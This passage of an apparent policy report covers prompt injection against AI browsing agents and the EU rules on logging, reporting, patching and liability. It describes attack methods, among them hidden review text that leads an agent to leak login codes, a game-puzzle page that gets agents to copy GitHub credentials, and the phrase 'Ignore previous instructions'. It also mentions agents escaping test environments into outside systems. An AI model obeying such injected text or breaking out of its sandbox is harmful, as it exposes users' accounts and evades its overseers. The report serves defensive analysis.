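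Even a complete record shows only the order of events. To find out whether the review caused the theft, an investigator can rerun the session several times with the review and several times without it. The reruns must use the same model version, so the log should name it. The law firm CMS warns that a model supplier's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight.

A manufacturer with millions of users will probably need a model to read the logs, which will expose that model to the attackers' text. Unit 42 begins its article by asking AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. The monitoring model's only tool should be the ability to raise an alarm.

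### How much to keep

A full record of the agent's work would include the traveller's emails, plans and account pages. A thief would find it valuable, and an employer could use it to watch staff. But a manufacturer that strips out all the content also removes the evidence of the attack.

The law both requires logging and limits it. From December 2027, Annex I of the CRA will require products, where their risks make it applicable, to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions, and to let users opt out. The same annex requires manufacturers to minimise the data they process. It doesn't specify what an agent's log should contain or how long to keep it. The AI Act is more specific about high-risk systems, which must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

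Several compromises are workable:

- The software can copy public text in full but describe private text only by type. It would keep the whole review, but record the email as "message containing a login code" without the code. This doesn't work when the attack arrives by email, because the malicious text is then private too.
- The detailed record can stay encrypted on the user's device, out of the agent's reach. The manufacturer receives only alarms, and the user decides whether to share the rest after a suspected hijack.
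- The manufacturer can delete full text after a few weeks unless there has been an alarm or a complaint, and keep the list of sources and tool calls for longer.
- The software can send the manufacturer a fingerprint of each public text, a short code calculated from its wording. The manufacturer can then find out how many agents read the same review. But nobody can reconstruct the review from the code, and changing one word produces a different code.

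A sensible default for a consumer's hotel agent would combine the second and third options. The device would keep a full record for about a month, and the software would automatically alert the manufacturer whenever it blocked a forbidden action. The manufacturer would learn of new attacks without receiving anyone's email. However, a theft discovered after two months would be much harder to investigate or prove in court.

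### Attacks found on the public web

In March 2026, Unit 42 published real attacks it had found in data that Palo Alto Networks' systems gather about the web. It described 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the attackers' instructions. The case most like the hotel example was a Costa Rican spa's page, which contained hidden text telling AI systems to write only positive reviews. Two other sites tried to make agents send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and one tried to make them buy running shoes. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it.

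In Unit 42's telemetry, the largest group of attackers, 28.6%, wanted only to make the AI produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data, and 6.2% tried to trigger payments. Unit 42 gives the share that tried to get past content moderation as 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in its chart.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad checker, and its other cases describe the instructions on the pages, not what any agent did. It also bases its severity ratings on the attacker's aim, so it rates a page with the hidden words "delete your database" as critical even though few agents that read the page could delete one. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks and advertises it in the same article, so it benefits if readers find the threat alarming. The cases are good evidence that people are trying prompt injection, but they don't show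 that it has harmed anyone.

Google also looked for prompt injections in April 2026, in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used the Gemini model to discard articles that only discussed prompt injection, and checked the remaining pages by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to win better treatment from AI search, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including a page that sends text forever and never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase may represent only a few pages.

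Khodayari and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common injections are. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 suspicious phrases, then reviewed the matches. More than half were false alarms. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had written 80.6% of these injections. Only 1.8% came from users, for example in comments, so injections like the stranger's review are rare, at least in this archive. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

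Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages containing them. The highest rate at which models followed the injected instructions was 8%, among smaller models given plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved, which helps a model identify where text came from. The trials measured whether models followed instructions, many of them harmless, so they don't show the chance of losing a login code.

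All these searches probably miss the more skilled attackers. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from Forcepoint, another security vendor, reports attempts to commit fraud and steal access keys, again found by searching for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". A review that imitates a user's request, the style that Ye and colleagues found effective, may contain no such phrase. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media. More importantly, the researchers searched pages rather than watching agents, so they could not have seen a successful attack on a user. Manufacturers' logs could show how many attacks have succeeded, which is one reason to require reports.

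### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the CRA requires manufacturers to report two kinds of event. The official text on EUR-Lex defines them as follows:

- An actively exploited vulnerability is one that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in a system whose owner did not allow it.
- A severe incident is one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or that has led or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems.

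Recital 68, part of the law's introductory explanation, narrows both reporting duties. It says a vulnerability is exploited when the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor used a flaw in its product to cause a security breach. It excludes flaws that researchers find in good faith, so neither Manifold's forged click nor Chaikin and Sahib's attack on Comet would require a report by itself. It describes a severe incident as one that affects the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as malicious code slipped into an update. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and Article 14's definition of a severe incident isn't limited to effects on those activities.

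The manufacturer files its report on a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team forwards it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. In the hotel case, the manufacturer can find the affected users only if it can tell whose agents read the review.

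| Deadline | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | An early warning, with the EU countries where the product is available, if known | The same, and whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, the measures taken, and what users can do | The nature of the incident, a first assessment, the measures taken, and what users can do |
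| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available: severity, impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix | Within one month after the 72-hour report: severity, impact, likely cause, and measures taken or under way |

Both early deadlines depend on when the manufacturer "becomes aware". According to Jones Day, under the Commission's July guidance this happens once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that the knowledge can come from a customer's complaint or a news report, and that the reporting duty continues after support for the product ends. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a way of finding out.

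This creates a bad incentive, because a manufacturer that keeps no useful logs may never be certain enough to have to report. The logging requirement should reduce the problem from December 2027. Until then, the main pressure comes from outside complaints and from fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A manufacturer that does investigate should write down when it reached its conclusion, because as of 11 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform did not record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability.

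The final deadline is also hard to apply to prompt injection, which has no complete fix. But a mitigating measure is enough to start the 14 days, and the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* accept remedies such as advice on workarounds or on disabling the affected feature. Blocking the agent's access to email would probably count, even though the model could still follow instructions in the next malicious review. If the manufacturer finds no measure, the 14 days never begin, although the CSIRT can ask for interim reports.

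### Three cases

In the first case, the hotel agent reads the malicious review and carries on comparing prices. No breach has occurred, so the manufacturer does not have to report anything. The CRA calls such an event a near miss, and anyone may report one voluntarily. But ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, state that the platform does not accept voluntary reports yet. A manufacturer can still contact its CSIRT directly.

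The answer is less clear if the agent opens the mailbox and the software then blocks the reply. The stranger has received nothing, but the agent has read private email on the stranger's instruction. The CRA doesn't specify whether access by the user's own agent is a security breach. It is safer to treat it as one, because the stranger had already got past the model and only the last check prevented the theft.

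In the second case, the agent posts the login code and the stranger uses it. This appears to meet the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, because the traveller gave only the agent permission to use the mailbox. The law sets no minimum number of victims. Suppose the traveller complains on Monday, and by noon on Tuesday the manufacturer is reasonably certain from the logs that the attack happened. The early warning is due by noon on Wednesday and the fuller report by noon on Friday. If the manufacturer blocks the route to the mailbox the following Monday, the final report is due within 14 days of that.

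Defining the "vulnerability" is harder. If it is the model's general tendency to follow injected text, a manufacturer could report its first hijack and none of the later ones, because ENISA requires only one notification for each exploited vulnerability. A manufacturer that knew of real hijacks before 11 September might never have to report, because the duty doesn't cover exploitation known before that date.

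It makes more sense to treat each route to harm as a separate vulnerability, because CSIRTs would then learn about new dangers without receiving a report for every reworded review. In this case, the route runs from a review to the mailbox and on to a public reply. The text doesn't specify whether vulnerabilities should be counted this way, or how different two routes must be to count separately.

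The same theft might also be a severe incident, since the product failed to protect sensitive data. Under the recital's narrower description it isn't, because the attacker did not affect the manufacturer's own processes. The manufacturer must choose one type for each notification on the platform. The exploited-vulnerability form fits better because it covers the method of attack and what users can do.

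If an injection in a review only moves one hotel to the top of an agent's list, it is doubtful that this counts as a security breach. The hotel's owner has manipulated the agent's function, but no data has leaked and no account has changed. Khodayari and colleagues found about 1,500 injections intended to improve someone's reputation, so requiring a report for every successful injection of this kind could make more serious reports harder to find.

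In the third case, the same wording hijacks agents from ten manufacturers, but criminals have so far used it against only one. That manufacturer must report. Whether the other nine must also report depends on where the flaw is. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre advises that when attackers exploit a flaw in a purchased component, each final manufacturer must report once it confirms that its own product is affected. If all ten agents run on the same model and the flaw is in that model, all ten manufacturers might therefore have to report.

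The CRA's definition supports this view, because it requires exploitation in "a system" without specifying whose. The recital supports the opposite view, because it refers to a breach resulting from a flaw in one of the manufacturer's own products. And if the flaw is the route that each manufacturer left open between reviews and email, there are ten separate flaws, and criminals have exploited one of them.

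The model supplier may see the attack across all ten products, but it probably has no duty to report it if it provides the model only as an online service. Article 14 requires the first manufacturer to report the attack to the authorities and to users, but not to the other nine manufacturers. Those nine might learn of it from the authorities or the news. When an attack works on every product, a shared warning among manufacturers would protect users faster than ten separate reports.

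### Practice since September 2026

ENISA's October answers contain no example involving an AI agent, and refer companies to the Commission's guidance for the meaning of both types of event. CMS connects prompt injection with the new reporting duties but doesn't say which hijacks must be reported. Because the platform keeps reports confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any manufacturer has reported one. ENISA has 24 months from the start of reporting to prepare its first trend report for the Cooperation Group, an EU forum of national authorities, so the first official figures may not exist until September 2028. Even then, outsiders will learn about attacks on agents from these figures only if ENISA publishes them and counts prompt injection separately.

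The reporting duty in Article 14 of the CRA also doesn't apply to deployers. An employer that discovers a hijack should still tell the manufacturer. If personal data leaked, EU data protection law may require the employer to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act has its own reporting duty, but it depends on the harm rather than the flaw. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

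- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities.

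The two duties overlap only partly. The hotel agent is not high-risk, so the stolen login code would need a report only under the CRA. A recruitment agent that runs purely as a cloud service is probably outside the CRA, but a hijack that made it reject qualified applicants unfairly might count as a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The AI Act would also cover these rejections if an ordinary error caused them, whereas the CRA treats a vulnerability as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it. The high-risk rules for recruitment don't apply until December 2027, so there is little practice to learn from yet.

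Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been examining two of these developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, over incidents they had disclosed in which their agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents did not involve hostile web content. In those that Anthropic described in September 2026, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

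The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Article 14 of the CRA would fit even less well, because no malicious outsider had exploited the agents.

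## Fixing flaws, updating models and ending support

Besides reporting a hijack to the authorities, the manufacturer has to repair the product to protect other users. In ordinary software, a developer corrects the faulty code and ships a new version. An agent that followed instructions in untrusted web content may contain no faulty code, so its manufacturer has to choose among several partial remedies and then check whether the chosen one worked.

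### One flaw in six products

In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that persuades an agent it is playing a game. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, the last step of the puzzle sent it to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to copy login credentials. The credentials were test data, but all six products tested copied them and gave them to the page.

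LayerX reported these responses:

| Product | Company | Date of LayerX's report | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
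| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

Five of the companies therefore had about eight months before the attack became public, and Anthropic had about five.

LayerX sells browser security software, and TechIntelPro lists Comet and Genspark among the browsers LayerX supports, so LayerX benefits if companies distrust these products. The vendors' responses are missing. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, asked them for comment but printed no replies. Malwarebytes, another security company, says OpenAI's change "blocks the proof-of-concept", which is a weaker claim than "fixed".

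LayerX also doesn't report how many times it retested each product. Suppose a patch cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 10%. A tester who tries the attack five more times has a 59% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the patch works, while a tester who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success and may conclude that it failed. This could partly explain why the verdicts on Atlas and Claude for Chrome differ.

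### Disclosing a flaw in an agent

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the manufacturer and allows time for a fix before publishing it. The process has worked unevenly for agents. Trail of Bits withheld the names of the products it attacked because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers could not tell whether their browser was affected.

Companies also disagree about what needs fixing. An attack called HashJack hides instructions for the AI in the part of a web address after the # sign. The browser never sends that part to the website, so the site's owner can't see the instructions. According to Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*, Microsoft fixed its Copilot assistant in Edge and Perplexity fixed Comet, while Google rated the problem low severity and called it intended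 behaviour.

A manufacturer could reasonably decline a report that shows only that its model follows injected text, because it already knows that. It has less reason to decline one that shows a route to serious harm, such as the one from a puzzle page to a private code repository. But OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on Atlas because it did not include a complete injection attack, although it showed how data could be stolen. Researchers who want a flaw fixed may therefore have to demonstrate both a complete injection attack and the serious harm it could cause.

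From December 2027, Part II of the CRA's Annex I will require manufacturers to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy and to give researchers an address for reporting vulnerabilities. Silence like that of the three smaller companies would be hard to reconcile with these duties. A manufacturer could still lawfully close a report it disagrees with, but it has to document its product's vulnerabilities and deal with them according to their risk, and an authority can ask for its reasoning.

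Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must also publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. If it has good reason, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. For prompt injection, a short delay may not be enough, because the same wording may work on other companies' unpatched agents. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by describing the route the attack took and leaving out its wording.

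Current practice falls short of this duty. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a repaired flaw in Anthropic's extension but reports finding no Anthropic release note confirming which version first contained the fix. OpenAI's release notes for its Atlas browser, *ChatGPT Atlas*, cover October 2025 to March 2026 and mention no fix for LayerX's attack.

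### Kinds of patch

Some flaws in agents can be fixed by correcting ordinary code. The flaw that VPNCentral describes combined two coding mistakes. Anthropic's extension trusted every site under the claude.ai domain, and one of those sites ran another company's faulty component, which let an attacker send the agent instructions. Anthropic corrected the extension, and the other company later corrected its component. When the flaw is in how the model reads text, the manufacturer has five main options. The times below are rough estimates because manufacturers rarely publish this information.

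| Change | Speed | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction to the model | Hours | Weak, because it is only more text in the same prompt | The agent may refuse harmless pages |
| Filter on incoming text or on actions | Hours to days | Lasts until an attacker finds wording that the filter misses | False alarms, delay and cost |
| Retrained model | Days to weeks | Better against similar attacks, uncertain against new ones | Behaviour may change on unrelated tasks |
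| Removed permission | Hours to days | Strong, because it works whatever the attacker writes | Users lose a function |
| Redesign | Months | Strong, if ordinary code enforces the new limits | Some tasks become slower or impossible |

LayerX recommends that agents notice when a page announces that normal rules no longer apply, that they ask before reading data in a logged-in account, and that users be able to limit what the agent can reach. A filter that looks for games would miss other cover stories, such as the invented company security policy that Trail of Bits used to mislead an agent. Limiting access to the code store would stop both attacks, provided that ordinary code enforces the limit.

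A week after Atlas launched, OpenAI made a small patch of this stronger kind by giving the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. A hijacked agent can no longer paste a password the user has just copied, but users also can't copy an address for the agent to paste.

Larger redesigns have greater drawbacks. Trail of Bits suggests replacing general browsing tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. A manufacturer might then need dozens of tools, and the agent would handle unusual websites poorly. Trail of Bits also suggests showing users the exact text that the model receives, including anything invisible on the page. But it expects people to accept long documents without reading them, and it warns that the check could become "security theater".

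A manufacturer will often need two patches. For example, if a review can make the hotel agent open the mailbox, the first patch can remove mailbox access the same day, and the second can restore it later with a better design. A company that buys its model usually can't retrain it and has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

### OpenAI's hardening loop

OpenAI described the most developed system of repair by retraining in December 2025. It uses a second language model as an attacker:

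1. The attacker writes a prompt injection for the Atlas agent.
2. A simulator runs the agent against it and returns everything the agent did, together with its reasoning.
3. The attacker uses this record to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, makes the attacker better at finding injections that work.
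5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model against the successful attacks and sends it to users.

OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI reports that this attacker found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside researchers had reported, some of which led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it can add techniques seen in real attacks to its own testing. The December update followed the discovery of a new class of attacks and gave all Atlas users a retrained model.

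This is a sound way to meet a duty to keep testing and repairing. But OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. The loop also misses any flaw its attacker can't find. In January and February 2026, after the update, Roesner and Kohlbrenner still managed to steal data across sites in Atlas.

The main weakness of retraining is that the agent can still read and send email, so only restricting what it may send can cap the harm.

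### The CRA's handling duties

Besides the rules on disclosure and testing, Part II of Annex I and Article 13 of the CRA will require manufacturers to:

- keep a machine-readable list of the product's software components, covering at least the top-level ones
- deal with vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk
- provide security updates free of charge, with an exception for custom products made for business customers
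- separate security updates from new features where technically feasible
- tell whoever maintains a component about any vulnerability they find in it
- handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

These duties work best for the parts of an agent that resemble other software. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the code behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. The delay is dangerous because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. A malicious review could send the agent to a page that exploits the old flaw, and the attacker might then control the whole browser. The fix already exists, so closing the gap requires no new research. An authority could compare the Chromium version in the component list with the current one and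 ask the manufacturer to explain the difference.

The component list helps less with the model, because it covers software in the product and a model that runs on a supplier's servers is probably outside the product. Even if the list included the model, a brand name alone would be of little use, because the supplier can change the model behind it. To know what it has tested, a manufacturer needs to record the exact model version, standing instructions, filters and tools for each release.

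The duty to tell component makers about flaws could fill a gap in the reporting rules. If a manufacturer finds an injection that works because of a model it bought, telling the supplier could lead to a fix for every company that uses the model. It is unclear whether an online model counts as a component for this purpose. How to tell the supplier shouldn't be an obstacle, since the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that the Commission's final guidance accepts established disclosure channels for sharing fixes.

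Separating security updates from features is harder for a model. Sorena, a compliance website, says the rule exists so that users don't have to accept new functions to stay secure. It cites the Commission's example of an exception, a repair that replaces a parser (a program that reads structured data) with a safer one that works slightly differently. A retrained model is a similar case, because developers can't ship its resistance to injection without the rest of its behaviour. The exception shouldn't cover a new payment tool released on the same day, because the tool is separate software.

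### When the model changes or disappears

A five-year support period is long compared with the life of a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. If a supplier retired each model after eight months, a browser maker would need eight successive models to cover five years, and each change would make the browser maker's earlier attack tests less reliable.

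The new model may be safer, but a manufacturer can't assume this, because Anthropic's coding tests ranked the same two models differently depending on the attacker.

The maker of the hotel agent would have a weak case for offering only one year of support because its suppliers offer no more. Article 13 lets a manufacturer consider how long suppliers support the components that provide a product's core functions, but the exception to the five-year minimum depends on how long people are likely to use the product, and many people keep the same browser for years. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's account of the Commission's guidance, says the five-year minimum applies unless the expected use is "demonstrably shorter".

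The duty requires the manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities, but doesn't clearly require it to keep every function working. If a supplier withdraws a model at short notice, the manufacturer could switch the agent off and continue supporting the rest of the browser. Customers who paid for the agent might have a complaint under consumer law, but they would be safer without an agent than with one running on an untested replacement model.

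Before release, a careful manufacturer would negotiate for notice of changes and for a period when both the old and new models are available. It could also keep a second supplier's model tested and ready. Alternatively, it could run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no supplier can withdraw it, but it would then have to do the retraining itself or rely more on limits outside the model.

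The CRA also requires each security update to remain available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. This duty suits downloaded software better than online models. A manufacturer can store an old browser update on a server, but it can't keep a retrained model available after the supplier has retired it.

### When an update is a substantial modification

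According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a product that receives a substantial modification is treated as newly placed on the market and has to go through conformity assessment again. For an agentic browser without a harmonised standard, that means another assessment by a notified body. Atlas's release notes list 17 sets of changes in its first 20 weeks, so a low threshold for substantial modification would stop development at this pace. With a high threshold, the original assessment would no longer match the product.

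A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. According to Schutzwerk, the guidance makes this depend on the effect of the change, not on the version number or the amount of new code. Even a small feature, such as a persistent login, could therefore be a substantial change.

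The Commission's draft guidance, as summarised by Addleshaw Goddard, suggested asking whether an update opens a new way in for attackers, enables new kinds of attack, or changes how likely or harmful known attacks are. Read literally, the last question would cover almost every new model, because each model has a somewhat different chance of following a malicious review. But the law's recital 39, quoted by Prighter, excludes security updates that reduce risk without changing the intended purpose, so OpenAI's retrained model of December 2025 would probably have been exempt.

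Several other Atlas updates make useful test cases, although the CRA's main duties did not yet apply to them.

In February 2026 OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails. The agent gained no new tool, but a hijacked agent that would once have given up might now search the whole mailbox. If a new model had this effect on an assessed product, the manufacturer should run the same adaptive attacks on the old and new models and compare both the success rate and the damage. If the results are no worse, or fixed limits on mailbox access contain any added damage, the manufacturer can reasonably treat the change as minor and update its documentation. A clear increase in risk would suggest that the change is a substantial modification.

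A company that replaces its own model plainly changes its product. If a company buys an online model instead, a better reading is that its browser still has to meet the requirements after the supplier updates the model, and the new model affects whether it does. The company might argue that the model is outside the product's legal boundary, so the update changed nothing in the product, but this would give the less informed company the lighter duty.

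At launch, Atlas's agent could not download files. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the browser in OpenAI's later desktop app can. Suppose the maker of the hotel agent adds a download tool so that the agent can save booking confirmations. An untrusted page could then get the agent to download a malicious file, an attack that the original assessment had ruled out. Adding the tool is very likely a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer had assessed and tested downloads before release and left them switched off.

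In December 2025, Atlas began letting users select text on a web page and ask ChatGPT to remember it. Letting the user choose the text reduces the danger, but a stranger may have written that text, and it can now influence later conversations. Atlas's agent mode could not read ChatGPT's memories at launch. If that limit still held, the worst result would be a misleading answer, and the update would probably be minor. If an agent that can send email also reads those memories, the feature gives web text a new way to influence the agent's later actions, and the manufacturer should treat the update as substantial.

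In January 2026, Atlas also added the ability to import cookies from Chrome, which could leave the agent logged in to many more accounts. This resembles the persistent login in Schutzwerk's example. The feature increases what a successful attacker can take, though it adds no new way to reach the agent.

The law firm Linklaters notes that under the draft guidance, a manufacturer doing a new assessment could reuse tests of unchanged parts and concentrate on the modified ones, while considering their effect on the whole product. That would save a lot of work on encryption or updates, but less after a change of model, since the model determines every action the agent takes.

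The same difficulty affects agents sold before December 2027. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that if an update substantially modifies such a product, only the modified part has to comply. The boundary of that part is fairly clear if the update adds a payment tool, but if it adds a memory that the agent consults in every task, it is hard to identify any part of the agent that the change doesn't affect.

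The AI Act's own test for high-risk systems exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. A provider could therefore specify before release how it will replace models and what results a replacement must achieve. Unplanned uses are harder to control. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, warns that an agent's intended purpose can be hard to identify, which makes it hard to tell when an update has changed that purpose.

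### Ending support

Atlas also shows how quickly an agent can be discontinued. OpenAI launched it on 21 October 2025, announced its closure on 9 July 2026 and shut it down on 9 August, less than ten months after launch. Stan reports that its functions moved to a ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser and to a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers.

The CRA's support duties did not yet apply, so they did not restrict this decision. For a product released after December 2027, a manufacturer might rely on Article 13(10), which lets it stop repairing an old version if users can move to the latest one for free. According to Schutzwerk, the guidance allows the move to require ordinary configuration work but not new hardware. OpenAI's users had to export their bookmarks, which seems like ordinary work. It is less certain that a general assistant app counts as a later version of a browser, and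 users who couldn't get the app on their plan or device would be unable to switch.

At the time of purchase, the manufacturer will have to state the month and year when support ends, and where feasible it will have to notify users when that date arrives. OpenAI gave about 30 days' notice before closing its Atlas browser. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advised users to move before the closing date because a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates, and warned that Atlas might no longer open after that date. A forced shutdown inconveniences anyone who missed the notice, but it is safer than letting an unpatched agent keep reading untrusted pages with access to its user's accounts.

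Shutting down the program doesn't remove the access it had. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes its memories and cookies, and says that deleting ChatGPT conversations doesn't delete them either. It directs requests about Atlas data to a privacy portal. It tells users to sign in to websites again in their new browser and not to share cookie files, but doesn't advise them to end their old sessions. A thief who copied those files from an old computer might still open any account whose session the website had not ended.

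On the closing date, a manufacturer should revoke the access tokens it holds on its own servers. It often can't end a session on another company's website. The traveller would have to use the "log out of all devices" setting at the mail provider and the booking site, so the closing notice should list the accounts the agent has used. An employer should close any accounts it created for the agent and change passwords the agent could read.

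Deleting an agent's memory means erasing both the copy on the user's device and the one on the manufacturer's servers. The CRA will require an easy way to delete data and instructions for safe decommissioning. Users may prefer to transfer this memory to their next product, but that would also transfer any false information in it, such as a phone number from a fake bank page. The manufacturer could instead transfer only the preferences that the user has confirmed, such as a liking for quiet rooms, and delete the rest. It may need to keep some logs longer if it is still investigating a hijack.

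A small company may close before it has done any of this. If closing leaves it unable to meet its duties, the CRA requires it to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. It should revoke its tokens and switch off the agent while it still has staff to do it, because an installed agent that uses another company's model may keep working until somebody stops paying for the model.

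## Who answers for harm

A fine under the CRA goes to the state, so it does nothing for a traveller who has lost photos or money. Finding out who pays means separating three questions:

| Question | Where the answer comes from | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke a security duty? | Product-security, data protection and network-security law | The manufacturer, if it left an avoidable route from a review to the mailbox, or an employer, if it gave the agent accounts that the trip didn't require |
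| Who must compensate the victim? | Liability law, payment law and contracts | The stranger, if anyone can find them, and otherwise perhaps the manufacturer, the bank or the employer |
| Who can recover the money from whom? | Contracts between companies and national rules on shared liability | A manufacturer that has paid the traveller may be able to claim from the model supplier |

The EU's main law on defective products doesn't require fault, so a manufacturer may owe compensation even if it followed every security rule. But the law covers only some kinds of loss, so a victim who suffered another kind may be owed nothing, even if the manufacturer broke several rules.

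### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, requires a manufacturer to compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. If a country is late, consumers there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

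Agents already on sale stay under the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the modification, including when the change is made through software. An agentic browser launched in 2025 that gains a payment tool in 2027 could therefore come under the new rules.

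The directive reaches further than the CRA because it treats software as a product whether the user installs it or uses it through the cloud. The start-up with a cloud-only agent probably has no duties under the CRA, but it is a manufacturer under the directive. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists the directive under smart devices and connected products, which is narrower than the directive's definition of a product.

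The directive also covers a model bought from another company. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer agreed to its integration. The agent's manufacturer is therefore liable for a defect in the purchased model, even though the CRA probably leaves that model outside the product. The model supplier is also liable if its model was defective and made the agent defective, unless it proves that the agent's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect.

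Hosting a malicious review doesn't make a booking site liable under the directive, because information is not a product. Open-source software is exempt only when nobody supplies it commercially, and supplying it in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. A company that builds free open-source code into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that code.

Many agents come from companies outside the EU. People harmed by these agents can also claim compensation from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one.

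### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can acquire new features, and which cybersecurity requirements apply to it. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective.

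A manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to be immune to prompt injection, because no agent on the market is. A claimant would reply that the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what specialists know, and that under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts will probably look at how the particular harm came about. People may have to accept that an agent sometimes picks a poor hotel, but they needn't accept one that can delete their files during a hotel search, since ordinary code could have prevented it.

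A rival's lower attack success rate doesn't settle the matter, because a product is not defective merely for being worse than another.

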